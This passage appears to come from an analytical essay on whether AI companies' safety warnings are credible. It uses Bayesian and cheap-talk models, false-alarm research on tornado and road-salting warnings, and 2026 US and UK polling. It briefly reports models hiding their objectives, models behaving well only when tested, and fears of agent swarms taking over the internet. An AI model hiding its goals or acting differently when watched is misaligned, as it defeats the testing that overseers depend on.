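These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real AI company. But the formula shows that a warning isn't evidence of safety just because it is self-interested. A critic who shows that a company profits from alarm gives good reason to think that it often warns when there is no danger. If it warned equally often whether or not there was danger, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the listener's estimate would stay at 10%. The estimate would fall below 10% only if the company warned less often when the danger was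 real than when it wasn't, and a wish to sell more software would not explain that.

The promotional company's silence would be surprisingly informative. The company stays silent in only 10 of the 100 dangerous situations but in 360 of the 900 safe ones, so its silence lowers the estimate to about 3%, compared with about 2% for the candid company's silence.

A company that gains from reassurance has the opposite bias. Suppose a regulator asks Harrow, the invented insurance software firm, whether its program treats injured people unfairly, and Harrow would admit a problem 30% of the time if there were one and 2% of the time if there were not. If the regulator initially put the chance of a problem at 10%, a denial would lower it only to about 7%, while an admission would raise it to 62.5%. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's specific admissions to investors about its models hiding their objectives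 deserve more weight than a general warning that impresses people.

Warnings from several companies add up only if each company has its own evidence. Warnings from two independent promotional companies would raise the estimate to 20%, but a second warning that only repeats the first company's announcement would add nothing.

### When listeners are unsure of the source

In practice, people do not know which kind of company they are hearing from. A listener who is 70% sure that a company is candid should weight the two kinds' chances of giving a warning accordingly. The chance of a warning is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.83 if the danger is real, and 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is about 3.3, so a warning raises the listener's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10% to about 27%.

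Now suppose that, before giving the warning, the company makes a claim about one of its products that turns out to be false. A candid company would do this with probability 0.05 and a promotional one with probability 0.5. The listener's confidence that the company is candid falls from 70% to about 19% (0.035 ÷ (0.035 + 0.15)). The same warning would then raise the estimate only to about 16%.

| Source of the warning | Chance that it is candid | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after the warning |
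|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly candid | 100% | 8 | 47% |
| Probably candid | 70% | 3.3 | 27% |
| The same source after one false claim | 19% | 1.7 | 16% |
| Certainly promotional | 0% | 1.5 | 14% |

Overclaiming about products can therefore lead people to discount a safety warning on an unrelated subject. Discounting it is reasonable only if a company that exaggerates in one area also tends to exaggerate in the other. If Harrow's sales staff wrote the false claim and its engineers wrote the warning, a well-informed listener would judge the two groups separately, but most people know only that both statements came from Harrow.

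The company could regain the listener's confidence by making claims that turn out to be true. If 95% of a candid company's checkable claims are true and 50% of a promotional company's are, each true claim multiplies the odds that the company is candid by 1.9. Four true claims in a row would bring the listener's confidence in its candour back above 70%.

### Cheap talk and credibility

How often a company gives false warnings depends on what it gains from being believed. Farrell and Gibbons showed, in a model of cheap talk, that a speaker who would lie to each of two audiences in private may be honest when addressing both in public. Speaking in public does not lead a speaker to lie if they would have been honest with each audience in private.

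A public warning therefore usually deserves more weight than one made privately to people who want to hear it. But publicity doesn't discourage exaggeration if different audiences reward the same exaggeration. A firm that calls its modest system dangerous might impress investors and also persuade lawmakers to pass rules that its rivals cannot meet. The accusations that AI firms use warnings to sell and to shut out rivals are thus more damaging to the warnings' credibility together than separately.

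A firm may also prefer to say nothing informative. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who has chosen which of two employees to promote and wants both to stay. If each would stay in the hope of promotion, the boss does best by not revealing the choice, since the truth would make one of them leave. An AI firm is in a similar position if investors already assume that its system is powerful and regulators assume that it is modest. In the earlier example, a true impression gained a firm 3 with one audience and lost it 1 with the other, so public honesty gained it 2. If investors and regulators already held these assumptions, either kind of firm would gain 3 by keeping quiet. Laws that force firms to disclose their test results take away that option.

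In laboratory experiments, Battaglini and Makarov found that speakers conveyed more information in games where honesty could be in their interest than in games where it never was, roughly as such models predict.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies reputation, which Farrell and Gibbons leave out. In Sobel's model, a listener has to decide whether to trust a speaker whose motives are uncertain. The speaker becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, so even a speaker with bad motives has a reason to be accurate for a while. Eventually, that speaker may benefit from using the reputation to get a lie believed.

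Suppose being trusted is worth $1 million a year to Harrow for the next ten years. Ignoring interest, it would forgo a $5 million gain from lying to keep that trust, but not a $15 million gain. Its honesty about small matters is therefore weak evidence that it would be honest when far more money is at stake, such as just before it sells shares. Legal penalties for a false prospectus help because they make lying less profitable at that moment.

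Epoch AI's tests suggest that AI developers report their scores on one well-known benchmark fairly accurately. But anyone with access to a model can repeat that test, so a large exaggeration would be risky. Accurate reporting there is weak evidence that the same developers would be accurate about how well they can contain an unreleased model.

### Signals that cost something

An act can be more convincing than a statement if it would be too expensive for someone who did not believe the message. The simplest case in economic theory is "burning money", in which a speaker visibly gives up something of value. Austen-Smith and Banks showed that this option can make possible some forms of communication that talk alone cannot support, and *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on their work.

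A company's warning is good evidence of concern only if it costs the company more than a bluffer would gain from it. If Harrow loses $5 million in sales because it stops selling its program for injury claims, and the publicity for its caution is worth only $2 million, the decision is good evidence of concern. If the publicity is worth $8 million, a firm with no concerns would do the same.

An employee who resigns and forfeits shares can send a strong signal, because the employee bears the cost while the company gets any publicity. Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI and the September 2026 resignation from Anthropic were both signals of this kind. Such a sacrifice is good evidence that the person is sincere, but weaker evidence that they are right. Someone who is already rich, or who expects to profit from fame, also sacrifices less than it seems.

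How much a single resignation proves also depends on how many people could have resigned. In a hypothetical industry of 2,000 researchers, each might have a 0.1% chance of leaving with a public warning in a given year if there is no serious danger, and a 0.5% chance if there is. The chance of at least one such resignation would then be about 86% without the danger and nearly 100% with it, so one resignation is almost no evidence by itself. Ten would be very strong evidence of danger, because we would expect two without the danger and ten with it. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is not true of colleagues who read the same internal messages.

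Withholding a product makes a company's warning convincing only if the company could have sold the product. By that standard, Anthropic's limits on Claude Mythos Preview count for more than OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2, because OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time.

Outside testing gives listeners evidence about the system itself, as well as about the company's sincerity. Suppose an independent tester would confirm a dangerous ability 90% of the time if it exists and 10% of the time if it does not. If a promotional company's warning left the probability that the ability exists at 14%, a confirmation would raise it to 60%. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos were useful in this way because they didn't require anyone to trust Anthropic's motives. A company that agrees to tests also risks having its warning contradicted, which a bluffing company would rather avoid.

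Giving a tester access is a useful signal only if the tester can examine what matters. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did not cover the company's safeguards, so the access it gave them was a weaker signal about those safeguards than about the agents' behaviour.

### What false alarms do to people

The calculations above describe how people should respond to unreliable warnings, and psychologists and disaster researchers have studied how people actually respond. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that in the small American town of Carnation, where an alarm sounded falsely several times, the mayor went to the evacuation site each time and found that "nobody's coming up". One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she thought waiting was probably the wrong decision.

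The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this false-alarm effect in laboratory experiments collected in *Cry Wolf* (1984). Participants were threatened with an electric shock, and in one version they received three successive warnings of it. They had three minutes to protect themselves, but most of those who did so acted immediately after the first warning. Breznitz wanted to know whether false alarms affected fear and protective behaviour in the same way, so he changed the instructions to control when participants had to decide. He also tested whether explaining the cause of a false alarm could restore the warnings' credibility.

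*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) cites experiments that found people respond to alarms in proportion to how likely they think the danger is. This can be a bad strategy. If ignoring a real alarm would be disastrous and responding takes little effort, people should respond to every alarm, even when only a quarter are true.

#### The road-salting experiment

*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reports an experiment that separates the quality of advice from its false-alarm rate. LeClerc analysed the decisions of 354 students who each played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night in play money, and failing to salt them cost $5,000 if the temperature fell to freezing, so salting made sense whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%.

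A computer program advised the students, and LeClerc varied how likely a freeze had to be before the program recommended salt. Each version had 18 freezes. In the table, a compliance score of 1 means that receiving advice made no difference compared with receiving none.

| Program advised salt at | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Freezes it missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
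| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% (best advice) | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The best possible advice was a false alarm 64% of the time, so a forecaster who often raises false alarms may still be honest and competent. Frequent false alarms may only mean that missing a real danger would be much worse than taking a needless precaution.

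Students trusted the program more when it gave fewer false alarms, but their obedience was highest at the two middle settings and disappeared at the 40% setting, where the program missed most of the freezes. Among students who saw only the advice, LeClerc found no significant difference in trust, obedience or decision quality between the 20% and 30% settings.

Telling students the probability of a freeze helped more. At the 20% setting, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and improved their decisions. Trust also rose, but the increase could have been due to chance. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) brought the work to a wider scientific audience in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*.

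In a related experiment, LeClerc gave some students a run of poor forecasts before a run of better ones, and their lost trust did not return. Real people may therefore be slower to regain trust than the listener who regained confidence after four true claims. But the students were playing a game for small prizes, and the false-alarm rates ranged only from 53% to 68%, so we cannot infer from the experiment how they would have treated a source that was usually right.

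#### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so researchers can study the effect of false alarms outside the laboratory. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios, controlling for other factors. A ratio one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between places, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

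These are large effects, but the study did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. It also found that longer notice of a tornado saved about as many people as fewer false alarms did, so forecasters could not have reduced casualties simply by issuing more or fewer warnings.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of a severe storm about what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to take shelter or other precautions. But a county's ratio did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. Almost 65% rated the frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most areas had ratios above 50%. If people stop responding because they remember false alarms, they should have noticed them, so some other difference between the counties may explain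 part of the result. Trainor and colleagues also urged caution about it.

Their interviews also suggest that people care about why a warning was wrong. About 40% of respondents described a false alarm as a reasonable warning about a storm that then changed. Another 35% called it a warning without good cause, and a few said forecasters had lied to them.

Lim and colleagues found no harmful effect of false alarms in their own four surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, and those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act. But warnings in these counties had been false almost 90% of the time, and about 30% of respondents lived where every warning in five years had been false, so the surveys provide little evidence about places where warnings are usually right.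 They also relied on people's own accounts of what they had done.

Older research mostly agrees with Lim and colleagues. Trainor and colleagues cite studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes that found no cry-wolf effect, and LeClerc cites research suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily from a hurricane will evacuate again. The evidence that false alarms reduce trust is better than the evidence that they stop people from protecting themselves, but the casualty figures are a good reason not to dismiss an effect on protective behavior.

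### How far weather evidence applies to AI

A tornado warning covers a specific place and a short period, so forecasters can soon check whether it was right. Most warnings about AI have no such limits. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction at over 10% within a decade, but a decade without extinction would be only weak evidence against his estimate. If the true chance were 10%, humanity would still survive the decade 90% of the time. Someone who initially thought a 10% risk and no risk were equally likely would still give the 10% estimate a 47% chance of being right after ten years without extinction.

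An extinction warning could also come true only once, and nobody would be left to record it. People can only ever count the times such a warning seems to have failed, so its false-alarm ratio would always be 100% and can't help them judge whether the warning is reasonable.

Warnings about AI can also prevent the harm they describe. For example, companies may repair software after learning that a model can break into it. If no attack follows, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the warning was wrong or the repairs prevented an attack.

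Breznitz distinguished "naive" dangers, such as storms, from "cynical" ones, such as an enemy who can exploit people's complacency. AI involves both, since a faulty system may fail whether or not anyone is paying attention, and a hacker can wait for a company to relax its defences. Models that recognise when developers are testing them may also make people less careful by behaving well in tests.

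Unlike weather forecasters, AI companies also sell what they warn about. Many people see forecasters' false alarms as honest mistakes, though some of Trainor's respondents accused forecasters of lying. People may be more likely to suspect an AI company of lying when its warning proves wrong, so its false alarms could damage trust more than the weather studies suggest. None of those studies tested a source with something to sell.

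Some AI warnings are specific enough to check. Within weeks, outside testers could examine what Anthropic said about Mythos. In September 2026, Dario Amodei worried that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and people will be able to compare that with what agents can do by September 2027. A record of such nearer-term warnings would be much better evidence of a company's candour than arguments about extinction.

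LeClerc's success with probabilities suggests that AI developers should give numbers when they can. But people who hear that a disaster is unlikely may ignore it even when it is worth preventing. In one of LeClerc's experiments, salting made financial sense when the chance of a freeze was about 17% to 23%. In that range, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only the forecast temperature.

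### The accusation of crying wolf

Joshua Saxe's July 2026 parable of the wizard and the wands is one example of the charge that people who warn about AI have cried wolf. The charge can mean that the public will stop listening, a prediction for which the weather research gives only mixed support. It can also mean that the public would be right to stop listening, which can be tested with the updating rule.

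Suppose again that a listener is 70% sure that a company is candid, and that the company issues a warning that proves false. If a candid company warns of imaginary dangers 10% of the time and a promotional one 60% of the time, the listener's confidence falls to 28%. After a second false alarm it falls to about 6%. A third warning, about a new danger with a prior probability of 10%, would then raise the listener's estimate of that danger only to about 15%.

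The charge therefore justifies paying much less attention to the company. But however many false alarms the company gives, its next warning still leaves the estimate at 14% or slightly more. A listener would be wrong to conclude that there is no danger, because the bad record is evidence only about the company.

When warnings about the same danger are repeated, each uneventful outcome is some evidence that the danger is smaller. Suppose a listener considers two theories equally likely: that each new model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, or that each has a 1% chance. After five releases without a disaster, the probability of the 10% theory falls from 50% to about 38%. That is a fair reason to worry less about the next model if it resembles the last five, but a weaker one if it is much more capable.

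Anyone making the charge also has to decide which warnings were false. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 came true with later models, so that warning was only partly false. It would also be unfair to hold one company's mistakes against another company, or against a university researcher who sells nothing.

In Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers were right to distrust the boy, but they still lost their flock. If the flock was worth 100 times the trouble of climbing the hill to look, they should have climbed it whenever they thought the chance of a wolf was above 1%. Their distrust was a good reason to send somebody else to watch the sheep.

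## What the cycles did to public trust and concern

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in late September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Many people must therefore have had reasons for concern other than trust in the executives who warned of the danger.

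At least 47% of Americans (74 + 73 − 100) both distrusted the leaders and worried about human survival. If distrust and worry were unrelated, the share would be about 54%. The totals alone can't show whether distrustful people worried more or less than everyone else.

People who distrust an AI executive may think that he lies, that he is honest but reckless, or that he puts shareholders before the public. Only a suspicion of lying is a good reason to disbelieve his warnings. Anyone who thinks he is reckless should worry more, because he controls the technology he warns about. Distrust also makes a company's reassurances less convincing, and people who doubt that a company can control its models have less reason to feel safe. This may be why 86% of those surveyed wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

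Many people's fears also differ from the ones executives describe. When asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Someone can fear misuse without believing what an AI company says about runaway agents, and may also worry about misuse by the company's leaders.

### Whether Americans think the warnings are sincere

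The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, about a week after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning. About half thought that AI leaders who warned that the technology could kill humanity believed it, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) concludes that people who doubt the industry's sincerity are "a loud minority".

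If 74% of Americans distrust AI leaders and 26% think the warnings are marketing, then at least 48% distrust the leaders but don't think their warnings are marketing. The estimate is rough because the figures come from polls with different methods. But it suggests that critics who call the warnings marketing have persuaded far fewer people than those who say AI executives can't be trusted.

The Politico question contrasts sincerity with marketing, although a warning can be both sincere and marketing, as Serazio argues. It also doesn't measure whether people think the warnings are correct, since a sincere executive can be wrong. And one poll can't show whether years of exaggerated product claims made people more cynical, because there is no earlier result to compare it with. Asking the question again after a well-known product failed would help. Pollsters could also compare how dangerous AI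 seems to people who call the warnings marketing and to everyone else. If the two groups give similar answers, overclaiming has probably done less harm to safety warnings than many people fear.

### What changed and what did not

Our World in Data points out that long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI is rare. Many pollsters ask a question only once, and small differences in wording change the answers a great deal. In the Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it "almost certain". But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June in which only 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Some of the difference may come from the events of that summer, but "likely" is also a much stronger word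 than "moderate".

"Concerned" is harder still to interpret. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might reasonably be very concerned about it, while someone who thinks it quite likely but centuries away might not be. Mentioning AI in a question may also raise the figures. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 56% of people were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI in the next year, but only 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job for any reason in that time. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, since it includes jobs lost to AI.

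Polls can reliably show a change in opinion only if they repeat the same wording. Quinnipiac University asked about AI's effect on daily life in April 2025 and again in March 2026. The March poll has nearly the same title as the September one, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The pollster YouGov has asked since 2023 how concerned people are that AI will wipe out the human race. The Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited.

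| Pollster | Answer | Results over time (adults surveyed) |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% in April 2025; 55% in March 2026 (1,397); 53% in September 2026 (1,202) |
| Quinnipiac | I would oppose an AI data centre in my community | 65% in March 2026; 72% in September 2026 (same samples) |
| YouGov | I am very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% in April 2023 (20,810); 43% in November 2023 (1,989); 36% in late 2024 (1,110) |
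| Pew | I am more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% in 2021; 52% in 2023; 50% in June 2025 (5,023) |

The September 2026 warnings barely affected the answers to Quinnipiac's question about daily life. The margins of error were 3.3 points in March and 3.5 in September, which makes the margin for the difference between the two polls about 4.8 points, so a two-point fall could easily be chance. The large increase came in the year before March, well before the attack on Hugging Face or Coxon's resignation. However, this question may have missed some of the effect, because someone newly afraid of a catastrophe might still expect AI to be useful in daily life until it happened.

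Opposition to data centres rose by more than chance would explain. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) attributes the broader backlash to rising electricity prices, which had been a problem for months. The warnings may have added to the backlash, but the poll can't separate their effect from that of prices.

Leading AI executives signed the extinction statement in May 2023, between YouGov's first two polls. Concern was no higher that November than it had been in April, so any alarm the statement caused didn't last. In the November poll, 18% were very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). By the end of 2024, the total had fallen from 43% to 36%, according to MarketingProfs.

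The false-alarm effect would predict such a decline, but people may instead have got used to chatbots or stopped hearing about extinction in the news. The trend later reversed, with YouGov finding that concern rose between March and June 2025, more than a year before the warnings of September 2026. If earlier warnings had made the public less responsive, the effect wasn't permanent.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* describes a similar reversal in its surveys with Bentley University. Semafor reports that nearly 40% of Americans now believe AI does more harm than good, up from 31% the year before, and that the increase followed two years of improving attitudes. AI companies made large claims throughout this period, including the two years when attitudes improved, which suggests that exaggeration did not steadily reduce the public's goodwill.

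Many Americans already disliked AI before the September warnings. In a spring poll by YouGov (2026), which let people choose several feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". An NBC News poll from February and March, reported by Fortune (2026), found 26% of voters positive about AI and 46% negative, a lower net rating than the immigration agency ICE received.

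After the warnings, most Americans wanted AI companies to slow down. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults from 24–28 September, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Support for stopping altogether depended on the options each poll offered. When the Politico poll offered a pause or continued development, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% wanted to slow down and only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Without earlier polls that used the same words, we can't tell how much of this caution was new.

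### Britain

British attitudes were similar, though Ipsos explains them differently. The share of Britons who saw more good than harm in AI products fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. Ipsos' *The British reserve* suggests that the decline may come from a perception that AI "is not living up to the hype". Only 35% of Britons felt that AI had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, compared with an average of 54% across 32 countries.

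This would be a direct effect of overclaiming, in which people heard that AI would transform their lives and then found that it hadn't. Axios described a similar gap in the United States, where most people find AI only modestly useful while many of its builders fear that it could destroy humanity. But Ipsos suggests disappointment only as a possible cause, and worry about jobs, privacy or the environment could also explain its figures. About half of Britons did not think AI's potential benefits to society were worth the harm to the environment.

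Polling also counts against disappointment as the main cause in the United States. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8% said slower. If most people felt the industry had promised too much, more of them should have found progress slower than they expected. But people may judge the pace of development by the news and the usefulness of AI by their own experience, so some could be both impressed and disappointed.

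A British survey shows that people can believe an executive's specific prediction. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of the 2,000 people surveyed in April agreed with Amodei's 2025 forecast that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In the same survey, 41% were afraid of AI and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. This agreement doesn't show that Amodei persuaded anyone, because many respondents may have expected these job losses before they heard his forecast.

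In another poll of 1,287 British adults, YouGov found 75% concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, close to the American figure in Quinnipiac's September survey. Britons also seem to share Americans' dislike of the companies. In *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, Hale (2026) reported in October that three in five were not fans of the big AI companies. In *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published during the September warnings, YouGov described public worry as growing. So the combination of distrust and concern is not unique to American politics.

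### What experiments can add

Experiments can show whether a particular message changes what people think. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms, or stressed its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks.

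The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risks but did not reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which already worried participants much more. This is good evidence against the idea that extinction stories make the public worry less about other harms. It is a weaker answer to critics such as Lennard, who fear that the debate as a whole has shifted, because reading a few headlines in one sitting can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. Newspapers also have limited space, so stories about extinction could displace stories about immediate harms even if readers can worry about both.

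Hoes and Gilardi compared different kinds of message rather than different speakers. To test whether people discount a warning because of its source, researchers could show participants the same warning, attributed at random to an AI executive, a university scientist or a government official, and show a control group no warning. If the warning raised concern less when it came from the executive than from the scientist, people would be discounting it because of the executive's stake in AI. The study would need about 1,570 people per speaker to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two speakers.

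The experiment could also test the effect of overclaiming. Before the warning, half the participants would read that the executive's company had made a false claim about one of its products. If they took his warning less seriously than the other participants, that would show that overclaiming about products damages the credibility of safety warnings, as the updating model predicts. A fall in trust alone would not establish this, because the polls show that people can distrust a company's leaders and still believe in the danger.

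### Other explanations for distrust

Overclaiming is only one of several plausible reasons for the public's low opinion of AI companies.

#### Jobs

In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share of employed people worried that AI might make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, and nearly 80% expected fewer jobs. People who think a company's product will put them out of work may dislike its leaders even if those leaders are honest.

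But fear of losing work is hard to separate from overclaiming, because companies have advertised AI as a replacement for workers since the expert systems of the 1980s. If Harrow, the invented insurance software firm, tells investors that its program will soon run a whole claims department, the claims staff may read about it. Their fear then comes partly from the exaggeration, even if they tell a pollster they are worried about their jobs.

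Reassurance about jobs may not help much either. Blue Rose Research concluded from its own polling that voters are "suspicious of leaders who say everything is OK". It also found that 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI-related job losses.

#### Data centres

Of the Americans who opposed a local data centre in March, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. People can object to all of these without a view on whether AI companies tell the truth. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) argues that hostility to data centres and fear of extinction are "two distinct channels of opposition". Quinnipiac's results are consistent with this, since opposition to data centres rose between March and September while expectations of harm in daily life stayed about the same.

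#### Social media

Many people already distrusted technology companies over privacy, misinformation and children's use of social media, and Google and Meta both run social media platforms and develop AI. In a June survey by ONS (2026), the national statistics office, the harms British adults most often associated with AI were difficulty telling whether news is fake (81%) and the use of personal data without consent (77%). Both are also common complaints about social media. If social media's record were the main cause of distrust in AI leaders, people should distrust leaders of other technology companies about as much. Testing this would require the same poll to ask about both groups.

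Some of the dislike may also be about the industry's ties to government. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that American voters were deeply sceptical of multi-billion-dollar federal contracts for AI.

#### Party politics

President Trump has championed AI, so his opponents might distrust the industry partly because of its association with him. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the best evidence for this. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Both groups had heard from the same companies for three years, so the companies' statements alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. But liberals and conservatives may have followed different news or reacted differently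 to the same statements.

Party makes less difference in some other polls. In the Politico survey, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. Party seems to affect how concerned people are more than whether they are concerned at all. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI, but 49% of Democrats were very concerned, compared with 28% of Republicans.

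#### Why polls cannot assign the blame

All of these causes operated at once, and people often can't say which one formed their opinion. There is also no comparison group that AI companies' claims never reached. A growing sense of concealment does not explain the 11-point rise in expectations of harm since April 2025. Quinnipiac found in March that 76% of Americans thought businesses were not open enough about their use of AI, which is closer to a complaint about honesty, but this figure had hardly changed over the same period.

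Among Americans who felt they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. The public's worry therefore doesn't seem to come mainly from ignorance. People who felt they knew a great deal may have learned about real dangers, but they have probably also heard more of the industry's boasts and warnings than other people.

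Better evidence could come from a poll that happened to be under way during the week when a company's exaggeration became public. Comparing answers from just before and just after the news would show its immediate effect, because jobs, electricity bills and party loyalties would hardly change within a few days.

### Concern and priority

People can fear that AI will destroy humanity and still put other problems first. In the poll that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought it likely and also ranked AI highly. The other 4% who ranked AI highly did not think extinction likely, so they were presumably more concerned about another effect of AI, such as job losses.

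There are sensible reasons for this apparent inconsistency. The question gave no date for the extinction, while bills arrive every month. Some voters may also doubt that politicians can do anything about AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% of adults trusted neither main party to do the better job of handling it. Others may not have thought much about their answer because it had no consequences for them.

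Britons also had more immediate concerns. In the ONS survey, they most often named the cost of living (88%), the National Health Service (78%) and the economy (70%).

Jain's poll predates the Hugging Face attack and the September warnings, so AI may have moved up the list since. Some later figures seem to suggest it has. According to Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of voters in September preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI. In October, Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quoted a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted the government to write new regulations. About 80% of adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an important government priority.

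These questions let people support action on AI without giving up anything else. The same person can call human control of AI, lower prices and better hospitals all very important. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 81% put safety ahead of innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal noted that it was unclear how people would choose between safety and competition with China. Jain's poll was a much better test of priority because it allowed only two answers. A pollster would have to ask voters for their top two issues again to learn whether the September warnings made AI safety more urgent to the public.

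## What the cycles did to policy attention

Governments devoted far more time to AI in 2026 than they had in 2022. Companies' statements may have influenced them in three ways:

- Bold claims, including warnings of danger, may have drawn officials' attention to the risks.
- Reassurance may have delayed rules or narrowed them.
- Distrust of AI companies may have given officials a reason to dismiss warnings.

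A rival explanation is that incidents and elections mattered more than anything companies said. The reasons officials gave for their decisions are useful evidence, because even officials who hide their real motives usually choose reasons they expect colleagues and voters to accept.

### Counting attention

American state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills even as federal policy moved towards deregulation, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026). Stanford HAI also counted 5 AI-related witnesses at US congressional hearings in 2017 and 102 in 2025. Industry's share of the witnesses rose from 13% to 37%. The 13% can't be from 2017, since one witness out of five would be 20%.

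Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, studied about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments. AI took up a growing share of the speeches between 2023 and 2026, though fewer than 1% were about AI and work even in 2026. Their data begin in 2023, so they miss any jump that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

More attention to AI need not mean more attention to its dangers. A minister who believes that AI will transform the economy may well decide to subsidise it. When politicians in the study talked about AI and work, 55% of the responses they proposed were to encourage or invest in AI, and only 22% were to regulate or restrict it. Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity.

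### London and Washington in 2023

On 24 May 2023, eight days after Sam Altman called for AI licensing at a US Senate hearing, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023), listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. All three executives signed the extinction statement the following week.

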